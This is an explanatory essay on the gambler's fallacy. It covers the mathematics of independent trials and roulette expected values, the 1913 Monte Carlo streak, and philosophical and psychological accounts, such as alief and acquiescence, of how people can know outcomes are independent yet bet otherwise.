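# The gambler's fallacy: can people know that outcomes are independent and still bet as if they were not?

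## Independence, the gambler's fallacy and three ways of acting on it

The gambler's fallacy is the mistake of treating an outcome of independent trials as more likely because it has not come up lately. A roulette player commits it by thinking red is due after six blacks in a row, and so does a lottery player who picks 17 because it has not appeared for weeks. Older writers call it the doctrine of the maturity of chances. It is also called the Monte Carlo fallacy, after a night at the casino there in 1913.

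Many people who feel that tails is due after a run of heads will also say, if asked, that earlier flips don't affect the next one. Some of them bet on tails anyway. They may be knowingly acting against this fact, or they may have forgotten it by the time they bet, or never quite believed it. They may also not care which side they back, or suspect that the game is crooked. Telling these possibilities apart requires being clear about what independence is and what a given bet costs.

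### Independent trials

Trials are independent when the result of one does not change the probabilities of the next. Fallacy Files' *The Gambler's Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of bad arguments, gives the usual formal definition. A and B are independent when P(A given B) = P(A) and P(B given A) = P(B), so learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, describes the simplest case, which statisticians call Bernoulli trials. Each trial has the same two possible outcomes, their probabilities stay fixed, and each result is independent of the others.

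Take a fair coin that has just landed heads five times. Let B be those five heads and A be heads on the sixth toss. The probability of five heads is 1/32 and the probability of six is 1/64, so the probability of a sixth head given the first five is 1/64 divided by 1/32, which is 1/2. (The 1/64 already assumes independence, so the sum cannot prove that a real coin behaves this way. The reason for thinking so is physical: nothing about the earlier tosses remains in the coin to affect the next one.)

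People go wrong because six heads in a row really is rare. Five heads followed by a tail is just as rare, and after five heads these are the only two sequences left. *The Every-Day Fallacies of Gamblers*, published in The Spectator in 1873, explained that when the first of two unlikely events has happened, its share of the joint improbability is "already surmounted". The article also offers a test. Suppose a player who has recorded every spin decides to back black, and a stranger who has seen none of them bets on red. If the record helped, the stranger would have a worse chance for not having read it, in a game that is supposed to be even for everyone.

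The hot-hand belief is the opposite expectation, that a run of one outcome or of wins will continue. *Metacognitive Awareness and the Hot Hand* gives the example of the tosses H-T-H-H-H, after which the gambler's fallacy leads people to predict tails and the hot-hand belief leads them to predict heads. According to The Spectator, the same gamblers held both beliefs. It is hard to infer gamblers' beliefs from their bets, because one of the two errors can explain whichever outcome they pick.

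### Dilution, not correction

People who think red is due often have a real theorem in mind, the law of large numbers. Roughly, it implies that over many independent tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will very probably come close to one half. If the first ten tosses are all heads, it can seem that the coin must produce extra tails to bring the share back.

The share of heads can approach one half without tails catching up. Suppose the coin gives ten heads and then lands heads on exactly half of the later tosses. After 1,000 tosses in all there will be 505 heads, or 50.5 per cent. After 10,000 there will be 5,005, or 50.05 per cent. Heads still lead tails by ten, because the later tosses have diluted the early imbalance without correcting any of it. With real tosses, the gap between the two counts tends to widen as tosses accumulate, while shrinking as a fraction of the total. Its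 typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses, reaching about 100 after 10,000.

Real roulette results show how little a streak affects the totals over thousands of spins. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Monaco Mathematics* (1927) reports one week's play at a Monte Carlo table, taken from a journal that printed the results for gamblers to study. Of 4,510 spins, 2,201 were black, 2,197 red and 112 zero. The two colours were closer than one should expect, since a difference of several dozen would have been ordinary. If a week of the same length opened with 26 blacks and then followed the odds exactly, black would finish with about 48.9 per cent of the spins and red with about 48.4. Red would still be 26 spins behind, but the gap would be hard to notice at a glance.

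The arithmetic shows that the law of large numbers gives no reason to think a streak is due to end, but it does not explain why people think so. Psychologists and mathematicians have built several models to explain this.

### Monte Carlo, 18 August 1913

The run of 26 blacks is the most famous example of the gambler's fallacy. Fallacy Files quotes the account in Darrell Huff and Irving Geis's *How to Take a Chance* (1959), in which black came up 26 times in a row on 18 August 1913. A near-panicky rush to bet on red began at about the fifteenth black. Players doubled and tripled their stakes, and after the twentieth black they thought there was "not a chance in a million" of another. The casino made some millions of francs that night.

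The players' figure was reasonable before the first spin, when the chance of 21 blacks in a row was about 1 in 3.7 million. After twenty blacks, the chance of another was a little under one half. The full run of 26 could plausibly have occurred. Schilling gives 1 in 68,411,592 as the chance that 26 spins chosen beforehand all land on the same colour, and the chance for black alone is half that. But Schilling also guesses that honest wheels have made about half a billion spins in all, and the longest run of one colour in that many spins should be about 27.

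The event is poorly documented. Huff and Geis wrote 46 years after it, and Schilling cites no source. Milad Haghani, a researcher in transport safety, writes in Open Forum's *The gambler's fallacy* that the exact losses are undocumented. Mohn (2024), in *Gambler's fallacy*, puts them at roughly one million dollars, which was about five million francs at the 1913 exchange rate and so may be the same rumour in another currency. The University of St Andrews' *Mathematicians Of The Day* says only that the house "supposedly" made a fortune. The principality's weekly, Journal de Monaco (1913), doesn't mention the event in its issue of 26 August, but that issue carries no gaming news at all, so the omission is weak evidence against the story. The run may well have happened, but the details of the crowd's behaviour are best treated as anecdote.

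Even if every detail is right, the story is about how people bet. Nobody seems to have asked them what they thought the probability of red was.

### What a bet on red costs

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets: 18 red, 18 black and a zero. A bet on red returns the stake plus an equal profit if red comes up, and otherwise loses. Its expected value, the average result weighted by probability, is therefore

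(18/37 × 1) − (19/37 × 1) = −1/37

for each unit staked, a loss of about 2.7 per cent. A bet on black has the same expected value. So does a bet on a single number, which has one chance in 37 and, as *Bunching of numbers in a non-ideal roulette* (2016) notes, returns 36 times the stake. American wheels add a double zero, and the average loss there is 2/38 per unit; *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) describes the payouts as arranged so that every one-unit bet costs the same.

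In some casinos, players don't immediately lose even-money bets, such as red or black, when zero comes up. *Long-term behavior of casino games* (2025) describes a rule under which the next non-zero spin settles these bets. The player gets the stake back if the chosen colour comes up and loses it otherwise. The Spectator reported much the same practice in 1873. The rule halves the average loss to 1/74 of the stake for both red and black, and neither calculation uses previous spins.

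This assumes a fair wheel, and gamblers have sometimes had reason to doubt that. *The life and work of Major Percy Alexander MacMahon* (2016) recounts how the statistician Karl Pearson studied published roulette results from Monte Carlo in the 1890s. The totals of red and black looked random, but other features of the results did not, and Pearson concluded that roulette there was "not a scientific game of chance". But suspecting that a wheel is biased doesn't justify betting on red after a long run of black, because if there is a bias, twenty blacks are evidence that it favours black. Fallacy Files makes this point about the man who broke the bank at Monte Carlo, who bet on the numbers that had come up too often. To defend the bet on red, a player would have to suspect that the wheel has a mechanism that evens out its results. Someone who believed that of an ordinary wheel would be wrong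 about the wheel but could still understand independence.

### Which outcome, how much, whether to go on

The Spectator was answering a reader who had described a system for playing at Monaco. The reader noted eight results on a card, say black, black, red, black, black, red, red, red, and then bet on the opposite colour at each of the next eight turns, reasoning that the same sequence had only one chance in 256 of coming up again. While losing, the reader doubled the stake. The Spectator replied that the card was harmless but useless, and that any effect the system had came from the doubling. The sequence of opposite colours also had one chance in 256, so the reader could have chosen colours without looking at the card.

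A gambler at a roulette table makes at least three decisions: which outcome to bet on, how much to stake, and whether to keep playing.

The first is usually a cost-free choice, meaning a choice between bets with the same expected value. After ten blacks, a bet on red loses 1/37 of the stake on average, and so does a bet on black. A player who fully accepts this still has to pick one, and may pick red from habit or because it would make a better story. So a bet on red after many blacks does not by itself show a false belief. Researchers have sometimes inferred one too quickly. *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, a study of how streaks affect confidence and betting, opens by taking the influence of recent results on people's guesses to indicate "a fundamental ignorance of the independence of turns". That may be true of many of the guessers, but the guesses alone cannot establish it. If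 players back red more often after black than after red, the earlier spins are affecting them, because mere indifference would not produce a lean in one direction. But this does not show whether the effect comes from a belief about probability.

The choice of outcome affects a bettor's expected winnings when the outcomes differ in probability or in payout. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and both sides pay the same, switching to tails after a run of heads lowers expected winnings.

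Following the fallacy is costly when it leads a player to stake more. The expected loss on red is 1/37 of the stake, so a player who raises the bet from one unit to ten because red seems due raises the expected loss tenfold. A player who starts with one unit, doubles the bet after every loss until a bet wins, and has enough money for ten bets will finish one unit ahead unless all ten lose. That happens about once in 784 attempts and leaves the player down 1,023 units. On average, an attempt loses about 0.31 units, more than eleven times the expected loss on a single one-unit bet.

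Yet even doubling does not prove that a player is committing the fallacy. The player may know that the tenth spin is no more favourable than the first and simply like a plan that nearly always ends in a small win. Or the player may be chasing losses, which means continuing to gamble, or staking more, to win back what was lost. A person can do this without thinking that a win has become more likely.

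Playing on is costly for the same reason, since each further bet has a negative expected value. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) calculates the expected loss for a gambler who doubles the stake after a loss on an American roulette wheel. It is 5.26 per cent of the original stake if the gambler stops after the first spin, and 10.8 per cent if they are prepared to play a second spin should the first lose. A gambler may keep playing in the mistaken belief that a win must be close, or because the evening is pleasant and they accept the expected loss as its price, and an observer would see the same behaviour in either case. Finding out how often real gamblers do any of these things requires observing them in casinos and lotteries.

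### What a clear case needs

To show that someone knows the trials are independent but acts as if they were not, an investigator must measure both the knowledge and the action in the same person. Group figures are not enough, because they can suggest a conflict between knowledge and action that no individual has. Suppose 100 people bet on red or black after a run of black. Eighty of them say correctly that red is no more likely than before, and they split evenly between the colours. The other twenty think red is due and all bet on it. The group as a whole gives 80 per cent correct answers and bets on red by 60 to 40, but the excess of bets on red comes entirely from the twenty who think it is due.

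The two measurements also have to be taken at the same time. A player who gave the right answer in a classroom last spring may not have it in mind at the table, and forgetting is a different failing. They have to concern the same game too, because someone can be sure about coins and have doubts about a particular slot machine. The useful measure here is the player's stated belief, meaning the probability the player gives when asked directly about the spin being bet on. The Spectator's reader falls short on this point. The article describes him as a thoughtful man who had struggled to free himself of the superstition and had not yet succeeded, which sounds like the conflict in question, but he was recommending the system to others, so perhaps he simply believed in it.

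The choice must also have something at stake. For example, a roulette table might pay the usual dollar of profit on a dollar bet on black but only 95 cents on red. After six blacks, a player says that red and black each have an 18/37 chance on the next spin, shows that they understand the payouts, wants to win as much as possible, and bets a dollar on red. The player has given up about two and a half cents of expected winnings to bet on a colour they had just said was no likelier than the other. A sceptic could still reply that the player recited the answer without believing it. Answering the sceptic requires an account of what it would be to believe one thing about the next spin and bet on another.

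## Accounts of how a person could know one thing and bet on another

### Belief measured by bets

The sceptic can appeal to *Truth and Probability* (1926), in which the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued that the degree of a belief is, roughly, how far someone is prepared to act on it. He thought feelings of conviction were a poor measure of belief, because people feel very little about things they take for granted. He preferred a method that was already old, which is to offer the person a bet and find the worst odds they will accept.

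Take the roulette table that pays a dollar of profit on black and 95 cents on red. Let r and b be the player's degrees of belief in red and black, and suppose that the player cares only about money and values every cent alike. A winning dollar on red brings back $1.95 and a winning dollar on black brings back $2, so a bet on red makes sense only if

1.95r ≥ 2b

The player's degrees of belief in red and black add up to 36/37, since the rest belongs to zero. The degree of belief in red, r, therefore has to be at least 49.3 per cent, which is above the true chance of 48.6 per cent. If the player still backs red when its profit falls to 80 cents, r is at least 51.2 per cent. The profit at which the player switches to black gives r exactly. On this view, the payment shows what the player believes, so anyone who pays extra for the colour that seems due does not believe in independence, even if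 they think they do.

Ramsey knew that cash bets measure belief imperfectly, because a dollar means more to a poor player than to a rich one, and some people enjoy betting while others dislike it. He therefore worked from people's preferences among whole outcomes, including everything they care about, instead of sums of money. For example, a roulette player who would enjoy having called the end of the black streak gets more from winning on red than from winning the same sum on black, and may give up five cents for that pleasure.

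In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note written in 1929, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this reading, the theory describes how a player's beliefs and bets must fit together to be consistent, but some players may not meet that condition.

### Other marks of belief

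Betting is only one of the things a belief leads people to do. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is thin. The skater says so, objects when someone denies it and draws conclusions from it, but also moves warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other people.

By the same standard, a player who believes that spins are independent will correct a friend who thinks red is due, see that a record of past spins is worth nothing, and advise a newcomer to bet on whichever colour pays better. If a player does all of this and still gives up five cents to bet on red, the betting test counts only the response that went wrong. The advice is especially informative because an adviser doesn't get the pleasure of having called the end of the streak. If a player bets on red but tells a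 friend to bet on black, something other than an estimate of the odds probably explains the player's bet.

In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne holds that cases like this force us to choose between belief's link to speech and its link to action, because only one can be part of what belief is. Marley-Payne argues against choosing speech. Schwitzgebel rejects the choice, and the roulette example suggests why. Someone who described the player as thinking red is due would wrongly predict the player's advice to the newcomer, while someone who described the player as believing in independence would wrongly predict the bet.

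If the betting test is not decisive, a person could know that outcomes are independent and still bet as if they were not. But a player who gives the right answer and makes the wrong bet may not be an example of this, because there are more ordinary explanations.

### Recited, or known but not in mind

Some players have learned by rote that roulette spins are independent, and can repeat this but not apply it. A player may even sincerely agree that each spin is independent while thinking that the totals must still even out by the end of the evening. That player doesn't understand what independence means, and their bet on red follows from what they actually believe. To identify such players, an investigator has to ask a question for which they have no stock answer, such as how much they would pay for a list of the last hundred results.

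Other players understand independence but don't think of it at the table. Schwitzgebel describes a driver, Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben sees at once that he will need another route, but he drives to the closed bridge the next day and again the day after. It would be odd to call him ignorant or to argue with him about the bridge, because he needs only a reminder at the right junction.

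Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that explaining people's behaviour requires knowing both what information they have and under what conditions they can access it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who makes a move without realising that it allows an easy checkmate. The player knows the rules and can see the board, so the problem is "one of access, not ignorance". Similarly, a gambler may remember that spins are independent when an experimenter asks about the next one, but not when looking at a board showing six blacks.

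This explanation works less well for a player who gives the right odds and bets on red a few seconds later. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler describes a similar case from her own life. She had left her wallet at home in New Haven and had to borrow cash from a friend in Baltimore. While explaining this to the friend, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. Gendler argues that she had not forgotten where the wallet was, since she had the fact fully in mind as she searched. But reaching into a bag is a habit that takes no decision. A bet usually takes some thought, so it is less obvious that someone could make one in the same way.

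A related proposal is that the player's confidence changes. Rowbottom argues in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that degrees of belief can be highly sensitive to context, so a person might sincerely say that death is not bad and then tremble when it approaches. Similarly, a gambler could believe in independence at home and doubt it after an hour of losing. Researchers who have observed gamblers at play have looked for such changes. Schwitzgebel objects that people sometimes have both reactions at once, which a shift from one belief to the other cannot explain. He also asks what the person believes when neither situation is present, such as while mowing the lawn.

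### Choosing the worse bowl

The best-known evidence that people can have both reactions at once comes from a choice between two bowls of jelly beans. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) offered people a dollar each time they drew a red bean. One bowl held one red bean among ten, and the other held a hundred beans, with more red ones but a smaller proportion. According to *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007), 61 per cent of participants preferred nine red beans in a hundred to one in ten, and 40 per cent preferred seven in a hundred. The mistake cost them an average of one cent a draw in the first case and three cents in the second.

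Denes-Raj and Epstein report that people knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance when there were more red beans. These reports make the experiment a model for the gambler. The pattern was weaker when drawing a red bean meant losing a dollar. People who made more of the poor choices also reported more gambling in their own lives, though this correlation can't show which causes the other.

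In an earlier experiment, as Dale and colleagues describe it, Kirkpatrick and Epstein (1992) offered people $8 for drawing a red marble from either an urn with one red marble in ten or an urn with ten in a hundred. The chances were equal, but the larger urn cost ten cents to use. A draw was worth 80 cents on average from the small urn and 70 cents from the large one after the fee, yet a substantial share of people paid for the large one.

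Neither experiment had a condition in which the larger container was also the better choice, so they couldn't separate the appeal of the larger number from carelessness. Dale and colleagues added this condition and had students at an American college choose between a small and a large urn 300 times on a computer. The students chose correctly 59.0 per cent of the time when the small urn was better and 75.5 per cent of the time when the large one was. They got about a quarter of the choices wrong even when the intuition favoured the right answer, so only the gap of roughly 16 percentage points reflects the intuition. Some of the 61 per cent who chose nine in a hundred therefore probably weren't paying attention. But the Dale experiment used closer odds and paid little or nothing, which may have made people more careless than they were with the jelly beans.

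The jelly bean experiment shows that people can know the right answer about chances and still have a feeling that conflicts with it, and this feeling seems to affect what they choose. But the experiment involved no streaks, so it can't show that the feeling that red is due after a run of black works the same way.

### A feeling that survives the right answer

The psychologist Steven Sloman argued in 1996 that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once because they have two systems of reasoning, one that works by association and one that follows rules. He defined belief broadly, to include any propensity, feeling or conviction that a response is appropriate, even one too weak to act on (quoted in Mugg, 2013, *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis*). By that definition, a player who works out that red has 18 chances in 37 but can't help feeling that it is due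 has two beliefs.

Sloman compares knowing the right answer while still feeling drawn to a wrong one to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after one has measured them. His best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. Many people judge it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Sloman could follow the proof and still feel drawn to the wrong answer. He asked five colleagues whether their own experience was like the Müller-Lyer lines or like a Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen in two orientations but never both at once. All five said that Linda was like the lines, but they thought the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors on a game show, was more like the cube.

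Mugg replies that none of Sloman's examples shows a person holding two conflicting beliefs at once. People may believe one thing, then change their minds when they hear the argument. Five psychologists who already know the theory are also unreliable reporters of their own thinking. Mugg proposes measuring mental effort instead. If people who have accepted the right answer about Linda are still suppressing the wrong one, they should be using more effort than people who never gave up the wrong one.

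Gendler accepts that something persists but denies that it is a belief. She calls it an alief, an automatic state that combines a representation, a feeling and an impulse to act. Features of the surroundings trigger it by association. In one experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues, participants saw sugar poured into two bottles and put a "sugar" label on one and a "sodium cyanide" label on the other. They were reluctant to eat from the bottle marked cyanide. In a later version the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were still reluctant, though less so. Nobody believed there was poison in the bottle. A roulette player's alief might be something like "Six blacks, red is due, put it on red", and a board of past results would be enough to trigger it.

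But Gendler's own view of betting fits awkwardly with this explanation. Her main case is a visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who trembles despite believing it is safe. One reason she gives for attributing that belief to the visitor is "Ask her to bet, and this is where she will place her money." On that view, a player who knows the odds should back black and feel uneasy about it. Yet in a footnote Gendler suggests that many judgements based on rules of thumb are decisions made on alief, and cites Denes-Raj and Epstein. Perhaps alief can sway a quick, small bet while belief governs more considered ones, but then a small bet is a poor test of what someone believes.

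Alief also differs from what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-belief in how it responds to higher stakes. Price's example of half-belief is a person who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks under it without a qualm when there is a train to catch. Gendler thinks alief persists even when the stakes rise. She writes that she could cross a glass bridge to rescue her child, but would still hesitate and shudder.

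### Noticing the mistake and letting it stand

In *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, Risen (2016), a psychologist at the University of Chicago, addresses why a person who has noticed the pull, and has time to resist it, would go along with it. Neither Sloman nor Gendler explains this. Risen starts from the common model in which a fast System 1 suggests an answer and a slow System 2 may or may not correct it. Risen argues that the model should separate detecting an error from correcting it, because people can detect an error and choose not to correct it, which Risen calls acquiescence.

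In an interview with The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, Risen distinguished three things that can happen after a superstitious thought arises. People may not engage System 2 at all, they may use it to correct the thought, or they may engage it and still act on the thought. The newspaper's example was students who avoid stepping on a seal in the floor of a campus building although they know it won't affect whether they graduate. These students give up nothing by avoiding the seal, so their behaviour is weak evidence of the third outcome, acquiescence. A real test would require people to give something up to follow the superstition.

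Daniel Walco and Risen report four studies in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* (2017). They looked for people who had a faulty intuition, acknowledged that it was irrational and still followed it, to their detriment. An earlier poster with the same title (Walco and Risen, 2016) describes three of the studies in detail.

In one experiment, participants chose between two trays of marbles for a chance to win $3. One tray had 10 red marbles in 100, a 10 per cent chance of winning, and the other had one red marble in nine, an 11 per cent chance. A control group got the same chances, but with one red marble in each tray. Everyone said which tray felt more likely to win, which they should choose "based only on reason", and which they wanted. Of 201 participants, 190 correctly named the 11 per cent tray as the rational choice. Among those 190, more people were tempted by the large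 tray than by its equivalent in the control group, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16 times in 100. Walco and Risen call this result only suggestive.

In the envelope study, choosing the worse odds cost much more. Participants knew that one of three envelopes held $5, chose one, and wrote their name on it. The experimenter then offered to exchange it for the other two. Keeping the single envelope meant a one-third chance of winning instead of two-thirds, an average loss of about $1.67. In the control condition, people chose between one envelope picked at random and the other two. Of 150 participants, 118 knew that two envelopes gave the better chance, and those who had chosen an envelope themselves were significantly more likely to stay with one. The task is a simple variant of the Monty Hall problem, in which Sloman's colleagues thought that the two answers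 alternate. But the result has another possible explanation. Giving away the winning envelope would hurt more than never having picked it, so someone who understood the odds might still keep their envelope to avoid that regret.

Regret is a less natural explanation in blackjack. With 13 against a dealer's 4, players tend to feel that they should take another card, although standing is better. Walco and Risen compared this with a hand in which standing was better by the same margin and also felt right. Of the 197 participants, 190 knew which choice was rational, but they still took a card far more often on the hand where taking one felt right.

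The fourth study used a scenario from American football, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*. A team protecting a lead late in the game has one last attempt to gain four yards, and can either try for them or kick the ball away. Participants learned that trying gave the better chance of winning. Of 205 people in the main condition, 81 felt that kicking was better while recognising that trying was the rational choice. More than half of those 81, or at least a fifth of everyone in the condition, chose to kick. Across the four studies, between 30 and just over 50 per cent of the people with faulty intuitions followed them.

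These studies come close to what a clear case needs, since they measure knowledge and choice in the same person, at about the same time, with something at stake. Walco and Risen point out that when following intuition means giving something up, people cannot be using it merely to break a tie. The weakness is that participants asked about reason can report what a rational analysis would recommend without quite accepting it. This worry is most serious in the football study, where someone might agree that trying is better on average but think that this game is an exception. Walco himself suggested that people are more likely to acquiesce when they can set aside what they know in general and find a reason why the present case is special. But a gambler who decides that tonight's wheel is special no longer believes that red and black are equally likely on the next spin, at least while the thought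 lasts.

Later work suggests that acquiescence occurs but is not universal. Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi (2021), in *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition*, asked participants for an initial answer, the rational answer and a final choice. They report acquiescence in all four of their studies, though its degree sometimes depended on the task and on how reflective the person was. Neither these experiments nor Walco and Risen's tested the gambler's fallacy.

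### In between, or divided

Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to insist, as the accounts so far have, on saying what the player really believes. If believing something is a matter of having many dispositions, a person can have some of them and lack others, and then it isn't quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. He compares this to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Someone who knows when it will crash doesn't need to decide whether it is stable overall. Likewise, one could describe the roulette player as someone who gives the right odds and advises friends well, but backs red after long runs of black.

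He also thinks Gendler draws the line between belief and alief too sharply. In her view, belief responds to evidence and alief responds to habit. But habits often adjust to evidence, sometimes at once, as when a driver who has started using a new car park turns the right way on leaving the office. And people's considered opinions can be very slow to change. Albahari (2014) goes case by case, treating some mismatches as alief and others as belief. Someone with a phobia of heights and someone who merely hesitates may need different explanations, even on the same glass platform. The same could be true of two gamblers who make the same bet.

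Schwitzgebel's description is accurate but doesn't explain much, since it would fit a player who has forgotten the odds as well as one who is defying them. A more structured version of the idea divides the mind into fragments. The philosopher David Lewis recalled once thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions, so he never noticed that they were inconsistent. *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* lists Lewis, Robert Stalnaker, Andy Egan and Gendler among the defenders of some version of this view.

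Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one state of mind mathematically as several sets of degrees of belief, each of which applies under a particular choice condition. A player might give red a chance of 48.6 per cent when answering a question and 52 per cent when placing a chip after six blacks. Within each condition, the person maximises expected utility. On this account, Ramsey's method of measuring belief by betting still works, but it measures only the beliefs that are active when the person bets. The player's answer to the question is just as sincere, but it belongs to a different condition.

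This solution may be too neat. If a player with a chip already in hand says the chance of red is "18 in 37" and then bets on red, the theory can still explain this by treating speaking and betting as separate conditions. But it could explain any combination of words and actions that way, so it needs an independent way to tell where one condition ends and the next begins.

### Weakness of will, and no conflict at all

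The subtitle of Denes-Raj and Epstein's paper, *When People Behave Against Their Better Judgment*, is close to how philosophers define weakness of will. A weak-willed person judges that one action would be better but intentionally does another, and may do so without any mistaken belief. For example, a smoker can reach for a cigarette after deciding not to, while still knowing that smoking causes lung cancer.

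The comparison fits some kinds of gambling better than others. A cigarette gives smokers something they want, but if a player wants only to win and believes that red is no likelier than black, it is hard to see why red at a worse price would tempt them. Perhaps red feels likelier, but then that feeling needs explaining, and weakness of will adds little to Risen's account. Or perhaps the player wants the satisfaction of calling the end of the streak. Betting on red for that reason is weak-willed only if they think the satisfaction isn't worth five cents; otherwise they are simply buying it. The comparison fits better when a gambler keeps playing. They can know that the next spin is as bad a bet as the last, have resolved to leave at midnight, and still stay because the game is exciting or because leaving would make the loss final.

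Finally, the belief and the bet may not conflict. Several laboratory studies have found people who say heads and tails are equally likely but bet on tails after a run of heads. If choosing tails over heads cost them nothing, their bets were consistent with what they said.

### Reminders, costs and the sense of conflict

The accounts lead to different predictions about whether it helps to remind the player that spins are independent, whether it helps to make the mistake more expensive, and whether the player feels torn. Gendler and Risen say something about each question, but the predictions for ignorance, divided belief and weakness of will are mostly inferences from those accounts.

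| Account | Does a reminder at the table help? | Does a higher cost help? | Does the player feel a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited but not understood, or never believed | No; the player needs an explanation | Only once it outweighs the advantage the player thinks red has | No |
| Known but not in mind | Yes, until it slips from mind again | Only if it makes the player stop and think | Not until the reminder, and then mostly surprise |
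| Two simultaneous responses (Sloman) | It may change the bet, but the feeling stays | Possibly, if it strengthens the reasoned response | Yes |
| Acquiescence (Risen) | Not much, since the player has already noticed the error | Yes, if the price of ignoring reason seems greater than the price of ignoring the intuition | Yes |
| Alief (Gendler) | Not much; new habits or hiding past results should do more | It makes a bet on black likelier, but the pull stays | Usually, as unease or hesitation |
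| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel) | It depends on which of the player's responses it changes | It depends in the same way | Sometimes |
| Divided belief (Elga and Rayo) | Yes, if it makes the same beliefs active when betting as when answering | Only if the new price changes which beliefs are active, or outweighs the ones that are | Not necessarily |
| Weakness of will | Not much; a limit fixed in advance should do more | Yes, once it outweighs the temptation | Yes, and often regret |
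| Free choice | There is nothing to correct | Yes, even a very small cost | No |

The timing of a reminder may matter as much as the reminder itself. Risen told The Chicago Maroon that an intuition would probably not take hold in the same way if knowledge of the general truth came first. If so, a notice at the casino door saying that spins are independent might work better than the same notice at the roulette table after six blacks in a row. If players merely forgot that spins are independent, one would expect the notice at the table to work better.

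There is little evidence on how cost affects the bias. Dale and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each red marble. Participants made fewer mistakes overall when they were paid, but the bias towards the large urn did not shrink. The incentive was tiny, though, because someone who always chose correctly could expect to earn only 30 cents more over all 300 rounds than someone who chose at random.

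A more informative experiment would gradually lower the profit on red until the player switched to black, and would ask for the chance of red at every step. A player who favours red only to break a tie should switch as soon as the profit drops by a cent. A player who believes red has a 55 per cent chance should say so when asked, and should hold out until the profit falls to about 54 cents. An acquiescing player would say 18 in 37 throughout but still accept a somewhat smaller profit on red, despite having no reason to do so at those odds.

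## Mathematical models of why a streak seems due to end

Sloman and Gendler explain how a player could give the right odds after a run of black and still bet on red because it feels due. But their accounts would work just as well if the run made people feel that more black was coming. Several mathematical models try to explain why people lean towards a reversal. Some describe a person who is wrong about how the coin behaves, while others describe someone who could understand the coin correctly and still be misled.

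### Small samples that should look like large ones

The oldest of these models contains almost no mathematics. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1971) argued that people expect even a small random sample to resemble the population it comes from. The name plays on the law of large numbers, which predicts such a resemblance only for very large samples. Someone who applies it to small ones expects a fair coin to give roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in any short stretch. After four heads, a tail would bring the stretch closer to an even split than a fifth head would, so the tail looks more typical of a fair coin and the person thinks it more likely. In 1972 the same two psychologists treated this as one case of representativeness, the general habit of judging how likely something is by how well it resembles its source.

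People also make this mistake about things other than coins. Suppose that the children in a city have an average IQ of 100, and that the first of 50 children picked at random has an IQ of 150. The expected average for the 50 is 101, because the other 49 should still average 100. Many people say 100. For that to be right, the other 49 would have to average slightly under 99, but the first child's score has no effect on theirs. Rabin (2000), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, reports that when Abraham and Schulz put this question to 22 people, 13 said 100 and only three said 101. Rabin also reports that Kareev asked college students to imagine ten tosses of a coin. About 48 per cent produced exactly five heads, which a real coin does about a quarter of the time. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found that people expected short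 sequences to be more balanced than they really are, even when they were paid for accuracy.

Tversky and Kahneman describe such people as believing that chance corrects itself, which suggests that these people don't grasp independence. But much of the evidence came from the psychologists' own colleagues. They asked people at professional meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result, and to estimate the chance that another 10 subjects would also give one. The median answer was about 85 per cent, when a reasonable estimate is about 48. Only nine of the 84 respondents answered between 40 and 60 per cent. Nearly all of these trained researchers would presumably have said that coin tosses are independent, but nobody asked them. A researcher can also accept that each subject's result is independent of the others while underestimating how much small samples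 vary. So although the survey is good evidence that training doesn't remove the intuition, it is weak evidence that anyone holds two opinions about the same toss.

The theory is also vague. It gives no figure for how likely tails should seem after three heads, or after ten.

### An urn that runs out of heads

Rabin's model, published in 2002, gives such figures. Suppose a person thinks of a fair coin as an urn of ten balls, five marked heads and five marked tails, and of each toss as taking out a ball without putting it back. After one head, four heads and five tails remain, so the chance of tails is 5/9. After two heads it is 5/8, and after three it is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. After five heads the urn holds only tails, so a sixth head is impossible.

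Real coins do land heads six times in a row, so anyone who thinks this way must suppose that the urn is refilled from time to time. Rabin assumes that they expect a refill after every two draws. In the formal model, they give tails a 5/9 chance on the second toss if the first was a head, but an even chance on the third toss whatever came before, so the figure of 5/7 never arises. Rabin calls this schedule "highly artificial" and adopts it to keep the mathematics manageable. The error is stronger when the urn holds fewer balls. One head raises the perceived chance of tails to 2/3 with four balls, but only to 500/999 with 1,000.

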